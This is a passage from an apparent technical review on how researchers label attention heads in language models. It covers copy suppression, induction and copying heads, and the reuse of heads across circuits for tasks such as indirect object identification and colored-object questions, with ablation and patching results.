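If removing the head shifted the predictions by 0.0100 on average, the reduced head would leave a shift of 0.00231, so it would account for 76.9% of the head's effect. The calculation averages the shifts before dividing, so positions where the head does a lot count more than positions where it does almost nothing. In the 1% of positions where removing the head shifts predictions most, the share rises to 88.1%.

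The result changes a good deal with the details of the test:

| What the test restricts | Measure | Share of effect preserved |
|---|---|---|
| Which tokens the head draws on, and what it writes | KL divergence | 76.9% |
| Only what it writes | KL divergence | 81.1% |
| Only which tokens it draws on | KL divergence | 95.2% |
| Which tokens the head draws on, and what it writes | Net change in prediction error | 82% |
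| Which tokens the head draws on, and what it writes | Absolute change in prediction error | 45% |
| Attention recomputed from predicted tokens alone | KL divergence | 25% |
| The same, with related words and fitted corrections | KL divergence | 61% |

The difference between 82% and 45% comes from positions where the head doesn't help. Head 10.7 makes the prediction worse almost as often as it makes it better, and these cases cancel in the net change but all count in the absolute change. The KL divergence also gives little weight to tokens with very low predicted probability, even though a small change in such a token's logit affects the error if that token is correct.

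The last two rows show a more serious limit. The main test restricts which tokens the head can draw on but keeps the head's real attention weights on those tokens, so it doesn't test whether copy suppression can predict how strongly the head attends. When McDougall and colleagues recomputed the attention using only the part of the residual stream that points towards each candidate token, they recovered 25% of the effect. They reached 61% only after including related words and fitting a separate scale and offset for every token in the vocabulary. They acknowledge that they can't explain precisely when, or how much, the head suppresses.

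Some of the missing effect probably comes from the wording of the label. In 42% of the cases McDougall and colleagues examined, the attended token was among the ten most suppressed but wasn't the most suppressed. In 90% of those cases, the most suppressed token was related to it, such as "prison" when the head attended to "prisons". They therefore suggest "semantic copy suppression" as a better label. Capitalised words also cause errors. In 39 of the fitted version's 57 worst failures, out of 6,000 cases, the head attended most to a capitalised word. McDougall and colleagues think the head was still doing copy suppression in these cases and their formula missed it. This is plausible, but confirming it would take a better formula.

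The idealised query also leaves out part of what determines where head 10.7 attends on IOI prompts. The researchers split the name movers' output into a part that points towards "Mary" and a part perpendicular to it. The perpendicular part had slightly more influence on where the head attends, and the researchers don't know what it represents.

When the researchers applied the same restrictions to the other heads in the last three layers, many kept more than half of their effect. Head 10.7 still scored highest, but its 76.9% is less impressive when heads with other jobs can score above 50%.

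### Anti-induction and larger models

Copy suppression also explained a second behaviour that had looked specialised. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) reports a few odd heads in models with more than 16 layers. In a repeated sequence A B … A, these heads attend to B, as an induction head would, but lower B's logit. McDougall's team calls them anti-induction heads. Someone who saw only this behaviour might conclude that the heads detect repeated sequences and suppress their continuation.

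McDougall and colleagues suspected a simpler cause. Induction heads write a prediction of B into the residual stream. Because B is now predicted and already appears in the text, a copy suppression head in a later layer attends to it and suppresses it, without needing to detect the repetition itself.

To test this, they measured how much each head in several model families directly lowers the logit of the correct name on IOI prompts, and how much it lowers the logit of the repeated token in random sequences. Among heads that did both, the two effects were strongly correlated, in models as large as Pythia-6B. The labels "negative name mover" and "anti-induction" came from unrelated tasks, but a single algorithm could account for both behaviors. This explanation is convincing for head 10.7 because the head's weights also support it.

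The evidence for the other heads is weaker. The correlation covers only heads that suppress on both tasks, and the researchers have no comparable account of how those heads work. They also compared anti-induction with suppression on OpenWebText. No head suppressed tokens in one setting and promoted them in the other, but some suppressed tokens in only one.

The label also fits larger models less well. In the 7- and 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 models, McDougall and colleagues found copy suppression heads with much weaker effects, and some that suppress copying on ordinary text but not on repeated random tokens. The heads also no longer divided into positive and negative groups on IOI prompts. They suggest that the behaviour is spread across more heads in models that have more of them. If so, "copy suppression" may describe one head of GPT-2 Small well but be a poor way to classify heads in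 larger models.

The researchers don't claim to know why the head developed. It may keep the model from being overconfident, as the IOI team had guessed, and removing its direct effect does change GPT-2 Small from slightly overconfident to slightly underconfident. It may instead correct crude copying by earlier heads. A third possibility is that it offsets a side effect of using one matrix for both embedding and unembedding, although similar heads also occur in models that use separate matrices. If the head developed to prevent overconfidence, "calibration head" might describe its selected function better than "copy suppression" does. The test on OpenWebText measures only what the finished head does, so it can't show which explanation is right.

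### A definition based on random tokens

"Induction head" was a vague term at first. Elhage and colleagues used it for a cluster of behaviours and mechanisms that tended to occur together in two-layer models. Olsson and colleagues wanted a definition that would also work in large models, whose weights are much harder to analyse, so they defined the term by behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens. An induction head must do two things:

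- **Prefix matching.** It attends to tokens that came right after an earlier occurrence of the current token or of the last few tokens.
- **Copying.** It raises the logit of the token it attends to.

In ordinary text, a head might attend to an earlier word just because that word would fit well in the next position. Random tokens rule this out because no token fits better than another, so only the repetition can guide the head.

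Under this definition, a head qualifies as an induction head if it does these two things clearly enough on random sequences, whatever else it does on other text. A high score therefore can't show that induction is most of what the head does. The ablation test on head 10.7, by contrast, was designed to measure how much of the head's behavior its label covers.

Many studies use only the attention half of the definition. In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, Crosbie and Shutova (2024) generate 50 random tokens, repeat them four times, and measure each head's average attention to tokens that followed earlier copies of the current one. They average these scores over five sequences and don't measure copying. In Llama-3-8B, about 3% of heads score 0.3 or higher, and the highest scores reach 0.98. Crosbie and Shutova call such heads "behavioural"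 induction heads, because identifying a true induction head would require checking the mechanism.

Their next experiment tests whether the labelled behaviour is what makes these heads useful. They gave the model ten labelled examples of letter sequences, some of which alternate between two letters (X H X H), and asked it to label a new one. The full model was right 91.3% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. Removing the top 1% of heads by prefix-matching score reduced accuracy to 59.7%, while removing random heads from the same layers reduced it only to 85.9%. They then kept the heads but blocked their attention to tokens that had followed a token similar to the current one. Accuracy fell to 65.3%, so blocking this one pattern caused most of the accuracy loss seen when the heads were removed. This is good evidence for the label on this task, although the blocked pattern is looser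 than the definition because it includes tokens that followed *similar* tokens.

The closest counterpart to the test on head 10.7 comes from Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, in a comment published with the paper by Olsson and colleagues. In two-layer models without MLP layers, he replaced a head's real attention with an idealised version of what its label describes. For a previous token head, this recovered 99% of the loss difference that ablating the head causes. For an induction head, attending to exact matches (and otherwise to the first token) recovered about 65%, and adding a rule for two-token matches, A B C … A B, recovered another 10%. The textbook account of induction therefore leaves about a quarter of the head's effect unexplained, even in a tiny model.

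### One behaviour, two mechanisms

Heads can also meet a behavioural definition through different mechanisms. In the best-known one, an earlier head marks B as the successor of A, which changes the later head's keys.

Olsson and colleagues saw signs of a different mechanism in GPT-2. An earlier head attends from the second A to the first and copies the first A's position. The induction head then attends to the position right after that one. Here the earlier head changes the induction head's queries, and the induction head matches on position, whereas the first mechanism matches on token identity. Both kinds of head pass the random-token test. They could behave differently on ordinary text without exact repetition, since a match on identity can extend to similar words more easily than a match on position.

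In both mechanisms, another head does part of the computation. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) describes an induction head as composed of two attention layers. *In-Context Learning Without Copying* (2025) uses "induction circuit" for the whole mechanism and "induction head" for the later part. The second usage is clearer, because the later head can't find B unless an earlier head has supplied the information it needs. Without that information, the later head would have the same weights but would no longer perform induction. The intrinsic label for the later head alone would be something like "attends where the stored previous token matches the current one, and copies".

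### How the IOI circuit uses induction heads

In the IOI circuit, the induction heads attend from the second "John" to "went". By definition they should then promote "went" as the next word, and presumably they do. But this can't help with the task, which depends on the prediction at the end of the sentence.

*Interpretability in the Wild* tested what the circuit uses from the induction and duplicate token heads by patching in their outputs from altered prompts. When the altered prompts changed the position information, the logit difference fell at least 88% as much as when the researchers patched the S-inhibition heads themselves. When the altered prompts had a different repeated name in the same positions, it fell less than 8% as much. The circuit therefore uses these heads almost entirely to locate the first "John". The experiment patched both classes together, so it doesn't show how much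 of the position signal comes from the induction heads. The researchers also didn't work out how the heads encode this signal.

They concluded that the main function of a component "does not always give a full picture". The induction label still correctly describes one effect of the heads' output, but the IOI task depends on another. Each head writes one vector, which can raise the logit of "went" and also carry information about position, and later heads read whichever part their own weights respond to. A reader who knew only the label would have predicted the heads' attention pattern but been wrong about their contribution to the task.

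### Copying tokens and copying words

The random-token test can only detect heads that copy individual tokens, because random sequences contain nothing larger to copy. In real text, words often span several tokens, and a head might copy the whole word at once. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) looks for such heads in four models with about 7 to 8 billion parameters.

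Their test uses names and phrases that span several tokens, such as "waxwing", which splits into "w", "ax" and "wing". The prompt has some random tokens followed by "waxwing", then the same random tokens again and a "w". A corrupted version has different tokens in the first half, so it contains nothing to copy. The researchers take one head's output at the last random token before the second "w" in the intact prompt and insert it at the same place in the corrupted prompt. The concept copying score is how much this raises the probability of "ax" after the "w". A head that passed on only the next token would raise the probability of "w" but not of "ax", so a rise for "ax" suggests that the head was carrying the whole word. For the token copying score, they replace the word with random tokens and measure the probability of the first one.

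The two scores were uncorrelated in Llama-3-8B and negatively correlated in the other three models, whereas they should rise together if the same heads copied both tokens and concepts. The best heads for each also attend to different tokens. When Llama-2-7B is about to copy "windowpane", its best token copiers attend to "window", the next token to copy, while its best concept copiers attend to "ane", the last piece of the word, where models tend to store information about the whole word.

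Ablation also distinguished the two groups. Without the top concept copiers, Llama-2-7B got worse at translating words and producing synonyms and antonyms, but could still copy nonsense. Without the top token copiers, it could no longer copy nonsense but did the other tasks about as well as before. It could copy lists of English words in both cases, since either group of heads is enough for that. With 32 token copiers removed, it paraphrased a sentence it would otherwise have repeated word for word. Llama-3-8B, after the same kind of ablation, rewrote a Python loop as a single line with the same meaning.

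In another experiment, researchers took the outputs of 80 concept copiers from a prompt that translated "child" from Spanish to Italian and inserted them into a prompt that translated a different word from Japanese to Chinese. The model produced the Chinese word for "child", which is not literal copying in the sense of the original definition. These heads therefore seem to carry a meaning that later components express in whatever language the text requires.

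Token copiers and concept copiers aren't completely separate. Feucht and colleagues found that ablating token copiers gave less clear results in Pythia-6.9B, and that the two groups were harder to separate on single-token words. Each model has a few heads that score well on both tests. Head 11.2 of Llama-2-7B, for example, is the third-best token copier and also attends strongly to the ends of words. The researchers suggest that some heads may just copy the next "thing", whether a token or a concept. In OLMo-2-7B, some of the best concept copiers had high token copying scores earlier in training, so the two kinds may share an origin.

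Olsson and colleagues had stressed the opposite, that the same heads do literal and abstract copying. One head they describe, from a 40-layer model, attends to the corresponding word when a passage appears in English, French and German. On random tokens, it scores 0.85 for prefix matching but only 0.20 for copying. Their example of a literal copying head scores 0.75 and 0.89. Such heads clearly exist, but Olsson's team chose theirs as illustrations. Feucht's team scored every head in four models, so the newer study is better evidence about what is typical.

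### A head that matches rhymes

*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) found a different mixture in Claude Haiku 3.5, one of Anthropic's smaller commercial models. The paper introduces a tool that shows what an attention head does across a large body of text, and it scores heads for induction on ordinary text instead of random sequences. Heads in early layers often copy literally, while those in the middle layers match more loosely.

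One of these middle-layer heads does some ordinary induction. When "I'm" occurs a second time, it attends to whatever followed the first "I'm". But in one poem it also matched rhymes. Its strongest attention there was from "gleam", which had not appeared before, to the line break after "dream". The researchers broke this attention score into contributions from pairs of features, which are directions in the model's internal states that correspond to recognisable properties. The largest contribution paired an "ea" sound at the end of a line, on the query side, with a line break after an "ee" sound, on the key side.

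They used the same method to break down the head's output. The largest term took a line break as input and promoted a line break as output, just as in a literal induction head. The head was looser than a literal induction head only in its QK circuit. Other heads in the model match words across languages, opposites, kinship terms such as "aunt" and "uncle", or the first items of two lists.

The standard induction score largely misses this behaviour, because it counts a match only when the two tokens are identical. A head that matched only rhymes would score close to zero even if it copied perfectly. The rhyme finding has a narrower basis than the figures for head 10.7, because it depends on a breakdown of selected examples and on short descriptions of features, which could be wrong in the same ways as descriptions of heads. Luger and colleagues don't report what share of this head's effect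 the rhyme rule explains.

### Whether "induction" names one computation

All of these heads fit a common template. The head attends from position $i$ to position $j$ when

$$m(\text{context at } i,\ \text{context just before } j)$$

is high, and then writes $c(\text{content at } j)$. Here $m$ is a rule for what counts as a match, and $c$ is a rule for what the head copies. In the original definition, $m$ requires the same token and $c$ reproduces a token. In the rhyme head, $m$ accepts a similar sound and $c$ stays literal. In the concept copiers, $c$ passes on a meaning, and the place the head attends to moves to the end of the word. The match can also become stricter. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) recounts a study by Akyürek and colleagues of models trained on artificial languages, in which some heads matched a short run of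 tokens, such as the last two, before copying what had followed it earlier.

Olsson's team offered two explanations for why one head might do both the strict and the loose versions. The head may apply a general rule that includes literal copying as a special case, since translating English into English is copying. Or it may copy literally when it reads tokens directly from the residual stream, and more abstractly when earlier layers have given related words similar vectors. In both cases the weights perform one fixed operation on vectors, and the head's behavior varies with what the vectors represent. That would justify a single intrinsic label for such a head, but not for the whole class, because the token and concept copiers in Feucht's study are mostly different heads.

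The template alone is not enough for a label. If any resemblance counts as a match, almost any head that copies from earlier text will fit, and "induction" becomes as uninformative as Klein thought "sensorimotor integration" was for a region of the cortex. With $m$ and $c$ filled in, the label can be tested on new text. "Copy suppression" already has this form, because it specifies both what the head attends to (a token that the model is predicting) and what the head does when it finds one. From the label "induction head", a reader can correctly predict that the Haiku head will promote a line break once it attends to one. The reader needs the matching rule to predict that, at "gleam", the head will attend to the end of the line with "dream".

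## The same heads found in the circuits of different tasks

If a label describes what a head computes on any input, the head should do the same thing when the model uses it for a different task. Merullo and colleagues tested this for the whole IOI circuit, in response to a common criticism of circuit analysis that each circuit explains only one task. If every task had its own circuit, a complete collection of circuits would be no easier to understand than the model itself.

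"Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models" compares IOI with a task called Colored Objects. Each prompt describes objects on a table, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and ends with a question about the color of one of them. A solved example comes first to show that the answer should be a color. The sentences look very different from IOI sentences, but both tasks require the model to pick one of a few candidate words from the prompt and copy it.

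GPT-2 Small does poorly on Colored Objects, so the researchers used GPT-2 Medium, which has 384 attention heads in 24 layers. It gets every IOI prompt right but only 49.6% of the 1,000 Colored Objects prompts. Its wrong answers are always one of the other two colors on the table.

### Counting the shared heads

The researchers traced both circuits back from the logits with path patching and kept the top 2% of heads at each stage. This was the strictest cut-off that still included every head they had assigned to either circuit. The two circuits then contained 32 different heads between them, and 25 of these belonged to both. With $A$ and $B$ as the two sets of heads, the overlap is

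$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|} = \frac{25}{32} \approx 78\%.$$

The Jaccard index measures the overlap between the two circuits as the number of heads in both divided by the number in either. The IOI circuit had 29 heads and the Colored Objects circuit had 28, and 25 heads were in both.

The paper doesn't say how much overlap to expect by chance, but a rough estimate is easy to make. Two sets of 29 and 28 heads, drawn at random from 384, would share

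$$\frac{29 \times 28}{384} \approx 2.1$$

heads on average, which is an overlap of about 4%. The real circuits share twelve times as many.

Drawing from all 384 heads may understate the overlap expected by chance, though, because some heads may matter for almost any prompt and others for hardly any. If only 100 heads had a noticeable effect on prompts like these, two random circuits would share about 8, and if only 60 did, they would share 13 or 14. Even then, 25 shared heads would be far more than expected by chance. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026), which compares the heads behind flattery and lying, uses a stricter test. It takes the top $\sqrt{N}$ of a model's $N$ heads for each task, so about one shared head is expected by chance, and it also compares the result with random sets that have the same spread of heads across layers.

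The measured overlap also depends on the cut-off for counting a head. *K-MSHC* (2025) reports that in Gemma-9B, the heads for grammar and arithmetic overlap by about 20% when weaker heads are included, but very little among the strongest ones. Merullo's team acknowledged that they had no exact way to measure how similar two circuits are.

### What the shared heads do

| Heads in GPT-2 Medium | In IOI | In Colored Objects |
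|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token and induction heads (such as 6.4 and 9.3) | Detect the repeated name | Detect the repeated object |
| Inhibition heads (12.3, 13.4, 13.13) | Steer the movers away from the repeated name | Attend to all the colors and slightly hurt the answer |
| Content gatherer heads (11.6, 11.7, 12.15) | Not in the circuit | Tell the movers which object the question is about |
| Mover heads (such as 15.14, 16.15 and 18.5) | Copy the remaining name | Copy a color |
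| Negative mover head (19.1) | Lowers the repeated name's logit | Mostly inactive |

Both circuits end with largely the same mover heads. In Colored Objects, these heads attend to the color words, and the more they attend to a color, the more they raise its logit. They do the same with names in IOI. Their importance varies between the tasks. Head 18.5 matters much more in IOI, while head 15.14 alone supplies 28% of the logit difference in Colored Objects. Because these heads copy colors as well as names, the label "name mover" is too narrow, and Merullo and colleagues call them "mover heads".

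The early parts of the two circuits are also similar. Duplicate token and induction heads attend from "pencil" in the question to the first "pencil" or the word after it. The most important of these heads also score highly on repeated sequences of random tokens, so there is evidence for their labels outside both tasks.

The middle of the circuit differs between the two tasks because repetition marks the wrong name in IOI but shows which color is right in Colored Objects. In Colored Objects, the content gatherers pass this information to the movers. When the researchers stopped the content gatherers from attending to the question, accuracy fell to 35%, about what guessing among three colors would give. Doing the same to three random heads from those layers left accuracy at 49.9%. The content gatherers also attend strongly to the word "color", but a label that included this would have described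 attention that made no measurable difference when the researchers blocked it alone.

The inhibition heads are active in Colored Objects even though they don't belong to its circuit. They attend to the three colors and to the answer in the solved example, which a "don't copy this" signal could sensibly target. But they don't attend more to the wrong colors than to the right one, and replacing their output improves the logit difference by 1–3%. They also attend to colors that occur only once, whereas in IOI they depend on a repeated name. So a label such as "suppresses repeated words" would correctly describe what they do in IOI but not what they do in Colored Objects.

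### Forcing the missing heads to attend

GPT-2 Medium narrows the answer down to three colors but often picks the wrong one. A working inhibition signal should help it choose correctly, so the researchers supplied one. At the last position of each prompt, they made the three inhibition heads and the negative mover head split their attention equally between the two wrong colors, without changing any weights.

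Accuracy rose from 49.6% to 93.7%, and the model made no new mistakes. Forcing only the inhibition heads raised accuracy to 81.5%, and forcing only the negative mover raised it to 78.1%.

If inhibition heads steer the movers, as the IOI account holds, the model should improve because the movers attend less to the wrong colors. On the 496 prompts that the model had answered correctly from the start, the movers' attention to the wrong colors fell by 8.7 percentage points on average, while their attention to the right color rose by 2.7. Their direct contribution to the logit difference roughly tripled. Across all the heads that were not intervened on, those that had mattered most for the original answer tended to gain most, with a rank correlation of 0.69.

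The repair experiment is much better evidence than the overlap. An overlap count shows that certain heads affect both tasks, which could happen even if they did unrelated things in each. The repair experiment tests a particular connection, found in sentences about people's names, on a question about pencils. It would have failed if the movers had ignored the new signal, or if accuracy had risen while their attention stayed the same.

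The 93.7% accuracy is less impressive than it looks. The researchers had to know the right color to force attention onto the wrong ones, so the figure measures how well the model uses a correct hint. Part of the gain also arises because head 19.1 lowers the logit of whatever it attends to, so pointing it at two wrong answers was bound to help. Head 12.3 has a similar direct effect, but it is too small to explain the improvement. The change in the movers' attention is more informative because it depends on the link between the two groups of heads.

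Forced attention also bypasses the QK circuit. The experiment shows what the inhibition heads write when they attend to a color, and how later heads respond. It can't show that the inhibition heads would ever attend to the wrong colors without being forced, and in the unaltered model they don't. In the terms that Barack uses for brain areas, the heads are competent to inhibit colors but don't perform this function on these prompts. The label "inhibition head" describes the competence correctly, but it would lead someone to expect that these heads help the unaltered model with Colored Objects, when they slightly worsen its performance.

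The content gatherers are in layers 11 to 13 and the inhibition heads are in layers 12 and 13, so Merullo's team suspected that the information about which object matters arrives too late for the inhibition heads to use.

*Talking Heads* (2024) supports part of the IOI account without forcing any head's attention. It isolates two components of the connection between duplicate token head 3.0 and inhibition head 7.9, both from the original IOI circuit. In long sequences of random tokens, these components separate repeated tokens from unrepeated ones quite well. The connection therefore carries information about repetition even when there is no answer to choose.

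### Circuits with less in common

A high overlap between two circuits would mean little if every pair of tasks showed one. Merullo and colleagues offer a contrast with the greater-than task, which Hanna, Liu and Variengien introduced in 2023. Its prompts look like "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", and the model has to continue with a number above 32. In GPT-2 Small, Merullo's team found essentially no overlap between the circuit for this task and the IOI circuit, in either the heads or what the heads do.

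They then traced the greater-than circuit in GPT-2 Medium, where the separation is less complete. Of its 18 components, three also belong to the IOI circuit (17%) and four to the Colored Objects circuit (22%). But nine of the 18 are MLP layers, which the comparison between IOI and Colored Objects left out. The other nine are attention heads and include three IOI heads, whereas nine heads drawn at random would include about 0.7 IOI heads on average. So the circuits share few components, but probably more than they would by chance. All three shared heads are induction heads, and they behave here as that label predicts, attending from the second "17" to the "32" that followed the first.

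The circuit for completing "The capital of France is" has 16 components. Only a quarter of them belong to the other two circuits, but these include four of the seven heads that write the answer, all of them movers. These heads attend to "France" and raise the logit of "Paris", so they can't be copying the word they attend to. Earlier MLP layers have probably added information about the capital at the position of "France", and the movers carry it forward. The label "mover" still fits these heads if it means carrying over whatever is stored at a position, but "copies the attended token" would be false.

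Heads can also play the same role in two tasks without being among the most important heads for both. In two bigger models, the researchers compared the ten heads with the largest direct effect on each task. The two lists shared five heads in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL. But four of the ten IOI heads in GPT-2 XL also acted as movers on Colored Objects prompts, and a fifth acted as a negative mover on both tasks. Larger models have more heads that can do a given job, so a low overlap isn't good evidence against an intrinsic label.

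### Shared parts and shared mechanisms

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, object to treating overlap as evidence of a shared algorithm, since a component may belong to two circuits only because the model needs it for every task. They compared the circuits for six tasks, including IOI, addition and science questions, in five models. With one method for finding circuits, ablating a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more, on average, than ablating another task's circuit. With a second method, the difference was 5.4 points. Which components were in a circuit depended more on the method than on the task. Circuits that one method found for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56, while those the two methods found for the same task had an overlap of 0.23.

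This is a serious problem for overlap as a general measure, but it applies less directly to the GPT-2 Medium result. Li and Subramani counted whole MLP layers as well as heads, and MLP layers made up most of the overlap. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six circuits shared 17 components, 14 of them MLP layers. Of the three shared heads, one mostly attended to the start of the text, and the other two attended to relevant words whatever the task. Merullo's 78% counts only attention heads, and the repair experiment tests more than whether a head belongs to a circuit.

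Another approach is to run one task's circuit on a different task. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, did this in GPT-2 Small. They corrupted every connection outside the circuit and measured how much of the model's performance survived:

$$F = \frac{m - b'}{b - b'},$$

where $m$ is the circuit's score, $b$ is the full model's score on normal prompts and $b'$ is its score on corrupted ones. If the full model scores 3, corruption reduces that to 0, and the circuit alone scores 1.8, then $F$ is 0.6. Hanna and colleagues also divided each result by the score of the task's own circuit, which may not be exactly 1.

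The overlap between two tasks' circuits correlated strongly (0.86) with how well each circuit performed on the other task, but this was mostly because of pairs at the extremes. In the middle range, overlap predicted little. The circuit for naming a capital's country and the circuit for naming a word's category (diamonds are gems) had an overlap of 0.58. The category circuit scored 0.61 on capitals, but the capital circuit scored only 0.2 on categories. The circuits for two variants of the greater-than task had a similar overlap, 0.64, but each worked well on the other's prompts.

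Cross-task performance also has weaknesses as a measure. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) points out that a circuit can score well by leaving out components that work against the right answer. The IOI circuit in GPT-2 Small contains two such heads, so a circuit taken from another task might score better than it should if it lacked them. The score also applies to the circuit as a whole, so it can't show that any one head kept its role.

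The choice of tasks also affects the result. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) found partial reuse between a symbolic task and an ordinary-language one, but both ended in a yes-or-no answer, so the shared heads might have been processing the answer rather than the evidence. IOI and Colored Objects also end the same way, by copying one of a few candidates from the prompt, so the movers are the heads one would expect them to share. The 2026 paper concludes from Merullo's results that reuse can happen, but that neither reuse nor its absence should be assumed in a new setting.

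### Letter movers in GPT-2 Small

In *How does GPT-2 Predict Acronyms?*, García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024) studied the same model as the original IOI analysis, so the two lists of heads can be compared directly. Given "The Cane Knee Lender (", the model has to produce C, K and L in turn. They built 800 such prompts from unlikely combinations of nouns so that the model couldn't have memorised the acronyms. They found a circuit of eight heads, and ablating all the others slightly improved performance.

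Five of the eight heads also appear in the published IOI circuit, which has 26 heads. Two sets of these sizes drawn at random from GPT-2 Small's 144 heads would share 1.4 heads on average.

| Head | Label in the IOI circuit | Role in the acronym circuit |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2, 4.11 | Previous token head | Previous token head, sometimes loosely |
| 5.8 | Induction head ("fuzzy") | Carries information about the previous word |
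| 9.9 | Name mover head | Letter mover head |
| 10.10 | Backup name mover head | Letter mover head; also carries information about the previous word |
| 1.0 | None | Previous token head, sometimes loosely |
| 8.11 | None | Letter mover head; also carries information about the previous word |
| 11.4 | None | Letter mover head |

The label "previous token head" applies to the new task with little change. Head 9.9 does something similar in both tasks, attending to an item that belongs in the answer and raising its logit. In the new task, however, the attended token is a capital letter with a space before it, and the answer is the same letter without the space, which GPT-2 treats as a different token. García-Carrasco and colleagues tested this conversion by passing capital letters through the heads' OV circuits. The conversion was clear when they added the four letter movers together but only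 faint for head 8.11 alone, so this evidence supports the label "letter mover" better for the group than for each head.

The label "backup" describes head 10.10's position relative to other heads in one circuit. It does not carry over to the acronym task, where head 10.10 is one of the four main heads in the intact model.

Head 5.8 may change less than the two descriptions suggest. Just after the model writes "C", this head attends partly to "ane", the token that followed the capital in "Cane". A loose induction head would do the same if it matched the two forms of "C". García-Carrasco's team didn't test this explanation, but it shows how two analyses can give the same computation different names.

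Zheng, He and colleagues (2026), in *S³martCirc*, also noticed the similarity between these two circuits and proposed labels general enough for both. A "passthrough" component moves information with little change, while a "functional" component transforms it. To tell them apart, the researchers compare the vectors at every pair of token positions, before and after the component acts. If $X$ is the component's input, $Y$ its output and $\text{Sim}$ the table of similarities between positions, the score is

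$$\text{FI}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert \text{Sim}(X) - \text{Sim}(Y) \rVert}{\lVert \text{Sim}(X) \rVert}.$$

A low score suggests that a component is passthrough, and a high score suggests that it is functional. Under this scheme, previous token heads and S-inhibition heads are passthrough, while name movers and letter movers are functional.

Anyone can compute these labels, but they are too broad to predict much. They put previous token heads, which attend to the word before, in the same category as S-inhibition heads, which redirect later heads. Zheng and colleagues accept this loss of detail to make the labels general. The score also depends on $X$, so a head could be passthrough on one task and functional on another. The method does find important components. On acronyms in GPT-2, masking the components it selected reduced accuracy by 97.5%, compared with 54.7% for the best alternative, but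 this doesn't show whether it assigned them the right roles.

### A shared core behind relation-specific heads

Researchers can also make the opposite mistake of concluding that each task has its own mechanism because the lists of heads differ. Language models tend to repeat words from earlier in a prompt even when those words don't fit, which is called contextual entrainment. If a prompt says that Tokyo is the capital of Japan and then asks for the capital of China, the first statement makes "Tokyo" a more likely answer. In 2025, Niu and colleagues found heads whose ablation reduces this effect, and argued that the sets of heads were largely specific to each relation, such as country and capital.

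Zheng and Shi (2026), in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, repeated the search for each of 19 relations in Llama-3.1-8B, which has 1,024 heads. Each search returned the 80 heads whose removal helped most. They also ran one search on a mixture of all the relations. The resulting "global" set shared an average of 32.8 heads with the relation-specific sets. Two random sets of 80 would share an average of $80 \times 80 / 1{,}024 = 6.25$.

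They also report that 75 of the 80 global heads turned up in at least one relation-specific search. But 19 random sets of 80 heads would together include about 63 of them, so this overlap is not conclusive. How often a head turned up is more informative. The researchers measured the effect of removing heads by dividing the increase in the right answer's lead by the decrease the distracting sentence had caused, so 1 means full recovery. Removing the 80 heads that the relation-specific searches found most often gave 1.35, close to the global set's 1.46. Removing heads that the searches rarely found gave 0.08.

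A set of heads still worked best on the relation used to find it, slightly better than average on related ones, and slightly worse than average on unrelated ones. Relation-specific sets also did more damage to the model's answers to ordinary questions without a distractor, presumably because they included heads the model needs for questions about that relation. A search on one relation therefore returns a mixture of widely shared heads and more specialised ones, without showing which are which.

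This shows a shared effect, but it doesn't show that the computation is also shared. Zheng and Shi acknowledge that ablation can identify useful heads but doesn't show how the model chooses between competing answers. The label "entrainment head" is still relative to a task, though that task now covers 19 relations instead of one.

### Three uses for a repeated word

In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (2026) found duplicate token heads serving yet another function. Their prompts contain short sentences with made-up labels, such as "foo" after pleasant events and "bar" after unpleasant ones, and end with a new sentence for the model to label. In Qwen3-4B, about ninety "reader" heads in the upper layers look up the examples that match the new sentence and copy their label.

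The model usually does this only if some label has appeared more than once. Sixteen duplicate token heads in the early layers attend from each label to its earlier copies, and later heads combine the results into a single signal at the end of the prompt. The reader heads attend to the labels when this signal is strong, but leave much of their attention on the first token and copy little when it is weak.

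The signal averages about +18 on prompts with repeated labels and about −21 on prompts without them. Ablating the sixteen duplicate token heads reduced it from +18.3 to −0.3, while ablating sixteen random heads changed it by at most 0.7. The duplicate token heads therefore account for about half of the signal, and Gao and Gao don't know where the rest comes from. With these heads ablated, adding the signal by hand to prompts without repeated labels raised the log-odds of the right label over the wrong one by 0.58, which nearly doubles the odds.

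In the two other models tested, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, ablating the duplicate token heads changed the signal in the expected direction, but the model's answers didn't change with it as they had in Qwen, apparently because the heads also carry other information. The link from these heads to the model's answers is therefore established only in Qwen. Llama also has heads that score highly on a standard induction test but keep the readers' attention on the first token. Ablating them makes the model better at retrieving labels, which would be hard to predict from the name "induction head".

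Detecting a repeated word thus has three different effects. In IOI, it indicates which name to avoid. In Colored Objects, it helps the model find the right color, and many of the same GPT-2 Medium heads do the detecting in both tasks. In Qwen, it indicates that there are labels to look up. "Duplicate token head" is accurate in all three cases because it describes only where the head attends. "Marks the wrong answer" would have fitted the IOI evidence just as well, and a researcher who saw the same heads in the Colored Objects circuit might have taken their presence as confirmation. But a head can appear in two circuits and play a different role in each, so a researcher who wants to support a label with a second circuit has to test on the new prompts whether the head still does what the label describes.

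## Heads whose contribution changes with the task

When researchers follow a group of heads from one task to another, they sometimes find that heads which hurt the answer in the first task help in the second. This looks like evidence against intrinsic labels, but as the earlier example of one computation with three task labels showed, a head that follows one simple rule can reverse its contribution too. To see what can cause a reversal, let $u$ be the unembedding column of the right answer minus that of the wrong one. A head's direct contribution to the logit difference at the last position $i$ is then

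$$\sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, u^T W_O W_V\, x_j.$$

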